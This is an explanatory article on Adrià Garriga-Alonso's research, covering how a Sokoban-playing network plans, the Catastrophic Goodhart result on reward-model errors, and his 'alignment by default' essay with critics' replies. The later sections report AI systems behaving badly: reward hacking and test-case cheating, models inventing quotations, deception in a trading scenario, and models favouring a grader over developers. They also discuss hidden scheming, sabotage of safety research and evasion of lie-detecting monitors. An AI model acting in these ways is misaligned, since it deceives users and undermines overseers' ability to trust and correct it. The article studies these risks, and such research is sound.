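Taufeeque and colleagues found both patterns. Most cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a cycle, the box probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without a cycle. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. But a poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster rise alone would not show what the cycles are for.

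Interventions provide the stronger evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the agent just before a cycle and made it think for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.

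They also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action (a no-op) that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent used the no-op instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent on both stayed roughly constant. Delaying therefore seems to gain the agent more reward than it loses, and walking is its only way to delay without a no-op. Some cycles persisted through every test and may be accidents.

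Planning can also continue while the agent makes useful moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained DRC-like agents that run their layers only once per move. They applied Bush's probes to a two-layer and a four-layer version. The four-layer network had the more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a network can make up for less computation per move by spreading its planning over several moves.

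### How a path grows

Probes can show that a plan exists without explaining how the network forms it. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, with Garriga-Alonso again as last author, inspected all 96 of the DRC's channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels. Of these, 20 mark box moves, 10 mark agent moves and 29 combine several directions. A box-right channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move right.

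Some path channels represent moves in roughly the next ten steps, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The later move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers to a short-term one.

The paths grow through kernels, which in this case are the network's convolutional filters. They let each square's activation affect its neighbours, and the same kernel can extend a path anywhere on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the process on a 20×20 level:

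1. Kernels that read the board mark a few squares leading away from the box and a few leading into the target. This starts one path forward from the box and another backward from the target.
2. With each pass, other kernels extend both paths by a square. Some continue straight, while others start a turn by activating a channel for a different direction. The straight kernels have larger weights, so straight paths usually dominate.
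3. The path from the target reaches a junction, where it could continue upwards or turn left. Because this path grows backward, these options correspond to pushing the box down or to the right. The two directions suppress each other, and the straight option wins.
4. That branch hits a wall, turns and hits another wall. Negative contributions at walls, boxes and targets stop paths from running through them.
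5. The negative value at the second wall spreads back along the branch, through the same kind of kernels that built it. The branch fades, and the other direction at the junction takes over.
6. The new branch meets the path from the box, which completes the route.

The agent has to stand behind a box to push it, so agent channels copy the box's route with a shift of one square. Other channels then select the next move. After each move, the new position of the agent or box cancels the part of the plan just carried out.

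Two edits support the account of pruning and competition. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative value at the wall positive, the network kept the branch it normally prunes and planned a route through the wall. In another level, which has two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one direction within a couple of moves. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both stayed active.

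The pruning result is less clear across 512 levels, where the same kind of edit prevented a path from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels but only 49% for short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that short-term channels also use negative values for competition and for avoiding traps.

### Does the explanation hold up?

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should lower the solve rate much more than erasing the memory of the other channels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each group's activations with those the network computes from the previous position alone, starting with an empty memory. This keeps only recent computation. The solve rate fell by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37, which suggests that the other channels hold some useful memory too. Replacing the activations of a random 37 path channels still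 lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference is not only due to group size.

They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 98.9% and 99.7% of cases for two small groups of channels that represent only the next action. For the channels that hold the plan, the fairest comparison is with the best-case probe results from 2024:

| Directions edited | Channels labelled by hand | Probes, best case |
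|---|---|---|
| Box | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent | 53.2% ± 2.1 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

On his MATS page, Garriga-Alonso writes that the directions he and his coauthors found by hand have "much more causal effect" than those from probes or sparse autoencoders. For the agent, the effect is about two and a half times as large as with probes. For boxes, which carry most of the plan, the gain is under four percentage points and the margins of error overlap. The table has no figures for sparse autoencoders.

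The best practical test was to run the network on larger boards. The DRC's final layers accept only 10×10 boards, so the team replaced them with a probe that reads the next move from the last recurrent layer. The modified network solved the 20×20 level above but failed on 30×30 and 40×40 versions because the activations in its path channels faded as paths grew longer. When the team multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the paths reached further and the network solved the 40×40 level. The fix is fragile, since the plan got stuck in a loop when the factor was 1.4.

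Four more DRCs, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The automatic method used to label their channels agreed only moderately with the hand labels on the original network (an F1 score of 73.7%), so the channel counts are approximate. All five networks have the same design and play the same game. Bush and colleagues also reported plans in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a DRC that played a simplified Pac-Man, but the detailed mechanism is known only for Sokoban DRCs.

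### Is it search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search explicitly. They could not find a value for each plan in the network's activations, or evidence that it held several plans at once. The thinking time it needed also did not track the number of positions explored by A*, a standard search algorithm.

The 2025 paper's first title made the opposite claim, referring to "learned search", a transition model and a value function. By December 2025, FAR.AI listed it as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, with a subtitle that calls the paper a description of "planning". The new title names the mechanisms and drops both "search" and "value function".

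The older title was partly justified. A transition model predicts what can follow from an action, and the extension kernels do roughly that when they lengthen paths by possible moves and stop them at obstacles. The 2025 work also found competing partial paths and a way of selecting between them, neither of which the 2024 work had found.

The value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates future reward, is more doubtful. Every step carries a penalty, so a longer route to the same target should have a lower value. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by inserting two unfinished routes into the network's memory, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter route needed two.

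The strength of a path depends partly on how soon it connects to the target. This usually favours short routes because paths grow at a fixed speed, but path strength is not an estimate of reward. The body of the paper calls the activations "analogous" to a value function, but the discussion section presents the DRC as a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function.

Whether this is search depends on whether that strength counts as an evaluation of a plan's outcome. The evidence supports something like a search for a route for each box, but it does not show that the network compares complete solutions. This matters because solving hard levels often depends on the order in which the player moves the boxes, and the network represents each box's path separately. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how or when it switches from one box to another. A small change to an obstacle or to the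 agent's starting square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

Part of the answer may lie in the 21 channels they could not label, more than a fifth of the total. They describe these as "not very useful" in their list of channels, but say in the main text that they are sometimes important and seem to play a part on harder levels.

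## Why did he fear AI systems that plan, and why did he change his mind?

Garriga-Alonso studied planning because he feared AI systems with long-term goals of their own. In a December 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, he described such planning as the most likely source of existential risk "without human intervention", though he thought most existential risk came from elsewhere. His argument relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that many goals share useful intermediate steps, such as seizing resources. An AI system that plans for the long term might take those steps whatever its final goal.

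In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Garriga-Alonso already expected a superhuman AI to understand human values, but he thought it would be hard to train it to act on them. He considered the existing methods for aligning language models a start, but thought they might leave hidden goals that would surface as the models became more capable. He thought humanity would probably lose control of its future after a few generations of AI systems developing better AI systems.

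### Finding a network's goals

People had worried about mesa-optimizers for years, but Garriga-Alonso saw very little experimental work on them. He wanted to be able to tell whether a given network pursues a goal, and if so, which one. Researchers could then change the goal, or look for a way to satisfy it without harming people.

He first planned to build small models with a known reward inside them, check whether probes could recover it, and then try the same probes on more realistic networks. He found how his earliest models planned so easily that he came to think they were unrealistic. He also avoided language models, because it seemed hard to probe for their goals, "whatever they are". DeepMind's Sokoban network was somewhere between those small models and language models. Because it did better with extra thinking steps, he guessed that it contained candidate plans and an evaluation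 of how well each one served the objective.

Taufeeque and colleagues later released their own version of the network as a model organism, a system that makes a problem easy to study, as fruit flies do in biology. They thought research on mesa-optimizers had stalled partly because nobody had a clear example.

Garriga-Alonso discussed this work with Daniel Filan in *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming* (2025), an episode of the AXRP podcast. They mainly talked about scheming, in which an AI system pursues long-term plans that it does not reveal, and what researchers should look for inside a network to detect it. They also covered the Sokoban networks and the reasons for studying planning in networks.

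The project made more progress on understanding plans than goals. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still list finding a network's "true goal" as an objective in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for a 2026 conference. They already knew which reward the Sokoban network was trained with, so the project did not test whether their methods could uncover an unknown goal.

### When the reward itself is wrong

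A network can also go wrong by pursuing its reward too well, if the reward is a poor measure of what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of sample answers, then train a language model to earn high scores from it. The score U is the true value of an answer, V, plus an error, X. To limit the damage from errors, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They maximise

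E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If true value is not also heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, yet give answers that are no better. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

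For example, suppose that the original model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t². A score above a million then has a one-in-a-trillion chance. A new model gives such answers with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02.

Further out in the tail, moving a millionth of the probability onto scores above a billion also adds at least 1,000, with an even smaller penalty of less than 0.00003.

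With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the penalty works as intended. As developers weaken it, the true value of the best model's answers rises without bound.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used the models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The team also searched for strings with unusually high scores. If the chat model output the best of these strings 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for so much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings,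 so it cannot rule out heavier tails.

Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, because errors in real reward models probably depend on an answer's true value. Suppose the scores are exact for very good and very bad answers, and noisy only for middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers whose scores were raised by noise, so selecting harder for score never finds the excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why earlier researchers saw true quality fall when a model optimised a learned reward too hard.

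The theorem for heavy tails proves only that bad models exist near the original. Training might not find them, and a bounded reward rules them out. For instance, a reward of one for passing a set of software tests and zero for failing is bounded, although a model can still earn it by cheating.

### The case for alignment by default

In his November 2025 essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argued that AI systems already do roughly what their developers intend. He started from the two dangers he had studied, flawed rewards and mesa-optimizers with arbitrary goals. If those fears were right, he reasoned, more reinforcement learning should have made models worse, but "they just get better at following developer intent".

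He first cites the honesty of current models, which he finds very hard to make dishonest by prompting alone. In a well-known test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, a model playing a stock trader makes an illegal trade on inside information, but Garriga-Alonso thinks the messages in the scenario hint that its managers want the trade. He also cites a result in which strong instructions for the behaviour raised its rate to nearly 100% and strong instructions against it cut the rate to nearly 0%. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a model with a reward based on a lie-detecting probe, and by his account lies fell from 25% to 5%. He had expected the model to learn to fool the probe, but it did not.

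Several readers disputed his description of models as honest. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF and received invented ones, even after insisting on real text. Garriga-Alonso tried the same file. The free version replied that it could not read the document, while the paid version gave a short, genuine quotation that it had not read from the file. He called the problem one of reliability, but accepted that such inventions are a kind of misaligned lie and shifted his view a little. Other readers argued that a model can produce falsehoods without any intent to mislead. They may be right, but the inventions tend to look like what the user wanted, so clear instructions to be honest are not enough to prevent them.

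He also expected greater capabilities to reduce jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. He cites evidence from his employer, FAR.AI, that he calls "basically a wash". Larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but they learned more efficiently from training against attacks.

### Cheating for reward

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Garriga-Alonso had expected reinforcement learning to produce much more of it. He thinks it declines with each new release, and that models will admit to it and call it wrong when asked. He guesses that companies now use the models to monitor themselves for cheating.

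A reader replied by citing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. On impossible programming tasks, the model cheated 35% of the time even when the prompt told it not to and asked it to report the problem instead. Another reader suggested that models disapprove of cheating only because they are still close to the human text they first learned from, and that more reinforcement learning would remove the disapproval.

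Later evidence partly supports the second reader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. This conflicts with the claim that more reinforcement learning simply makes models better at following their developers' intent. But the run included no safety training, so the result shows the direction in which reinforcement learning pushes a model, not how a released model behaves.

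### Reasoning that people can read

Garriga-Alonso thinks the biggest objection is that current models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He argues that models can't yet hide scheming in their chain of thought (the text in which they work through a problem before answering) unless someone trains them to, and that nobody has seen them plan a takeover. Their training data is already full of stories about AI takeovers, so he sees no reason why the idea would suddenly appear in their reasoning later.

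One reader compared this to a chess program, which does not steer towards good endgames until it is strong enough to recognise them. Another pointed out that current chains of thought are short, and that an agent learning over a long period would have more chances to consider unusual ways of reaching its goals. Garriga-Alonso conceded this was fair but still expected models to keep rejecting plans for takeover.

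Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, raised a different problem in an online exchange with him. Hubinger's main fear is that a misaligned model will sabotage safety research. A model might do this just by reversing the sign of an experimental result, which requires hardly any written reasoning. Another participant replied that a model would have to reason much more to avoid detection if people cross-checked its work and set traps for it. So readable reasoning is useful mainly alongside other checks, and only while models reason in text that people can understand.

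### Values from human text

In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Garriga-Alonso says that pretraining, the first stage of training, on huge amounts of human text, produces a model that "understands human values fairly innately". He had already expected AI to understand human values, but he now thinks it takes little further training to make a model act on them. He points to methods in which developers write down principles and the model learns to apply them. He argues that these methods could hardly work if the model did not already have a detailed concept of goodness.

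Hubinger agrees that this describes current models and is the main hope for future ones. He worries about heavy training on tasks where seeking power or resources earns more reward. A good starting point does not help much if only models that seek power score well. He put the chance of catastrophe from each of his scenarios below 50%, so the two men disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest.

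The strongest recent support for Garriga-Alonso's view is *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Good values can therefore carry over to new situations, but this depends on how developers teach them, and a good score on one test can be misleading.

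OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, that models trained on text about malicious AI come to behave like it. Garriga-Alonso draws the opposite conclusion, since models have been trained on all this text and still do not plot takeovers.

### Room for mistakes

In a passage that Transformer quotes, Garriga-Alonso also writes that developers can fail repeatedly at alignment without disaster and learn from each failure. New models are expensive and improve gradually, so he does not expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage. Each aligned model can then help supervise the next, which is only slightly more capable. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, likewise argues that safeguards can develop step by step with the models.

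As evidence that this can work, Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment in which people without the relevant expertise, helped by an imperfect AI model, did better than either the people or the model alone. Critics replied that this was only because the people and the model were good at different things. In one case, a person asked the model for the passage supporting its answer and noticed that the passage supported a different answer. People could not help in this way if the AI were better at everything. Garriga-Alonso still found the result encouraging, but accepted that a proper test may have to wait for superhuman models.

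Hubinger thinks a misaligned model could be dangerous without a decisive advantage. It could help design its successor and align that successor with itself, leaving any takeover to a more capable system. Hubinger also argued that the gap between successive models grows, because the length of the tasks they can complete grows exponentially. Another participant objected that this depends on the measure, since scores based on how often one model beats another rise roughly linearly.

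In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, without making the models less capable. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced human researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This supports the plan of using each generation of AI to improve the next. But people could already measure all ten failures, and the critics worry most about failures that people cannot detect.

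Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that much would start to break down once models were far beyond human level. Garriga-Alonso cites no direct tests on such models. He argues that researchers will approach that level gradually, with better tools at each step.

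### What he wants studied now

Garriga-Alonso wrote at the start of the essay that he was "not fully convinced" of his conclusion, and at the end he called the essay "a bit ranty". He wanted companies to keep doing "all the obvious things" and to watch for warning signs. He also told Hubinger that the situation would be terrible if everyone stopped working on alignment. His "default" therefore includes a large continuing effort by AI companies, but he doubted that many other people needed to join it. According to Transformer, he quit his job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

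In the essay, he suggested turning to other problems, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the danger of one person gaining permanent power over everyone. But he has not given up alignment research. On his MATS page, he writes that alignment is basically solved for current models, and that the strongest reasons for doubt concern future models with heavy outcome-based training. Such training rewards only the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Hubinger has a similar concern about heavy reinforcement learning.

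He wants to try such training before companies depend on it. In one proposed experiment, a model would learn in a faulty programming environment that gives a high reward whenever no test fails, even if the program is useless. The model would have some control over which examples it learns from, so researchers could see whether it avoids learning to cheat or uses that control to get easy reward.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights during use, is another gap in the case for alignment by default. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many current methods for testing and aligning models assume a single model that does not change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares learning on the job to a new phase of training whose objective is to do the job well. An agent might drift towards whatever behaviour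 scores best at work, to an extent that would depend on the limits on its updates.

When a reader first raised this, Garriga-Alonso expected models to write training data that reminded their future selves to be good. He later agreed that the question was open because nobody had such systems to test. His proposed solution is to let a model develop its values during training, with some choice over what it learns and regular prompts to reflect on its actions. He hopes its values would then survive new information and greater capabilities. He offers no results for this research proposal yet.

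Even AI systems that reliably follow their developers could serve groups in conflict with one another. Garriga-Alonso therefore wants tools that help rivals cooperate without much trust. One project would test whether one model can detect another's lies by reading its activations during a game such as Among Us, even while the other model learns to evade detection. Another project would let outsiders verify what computations a data centre is running.
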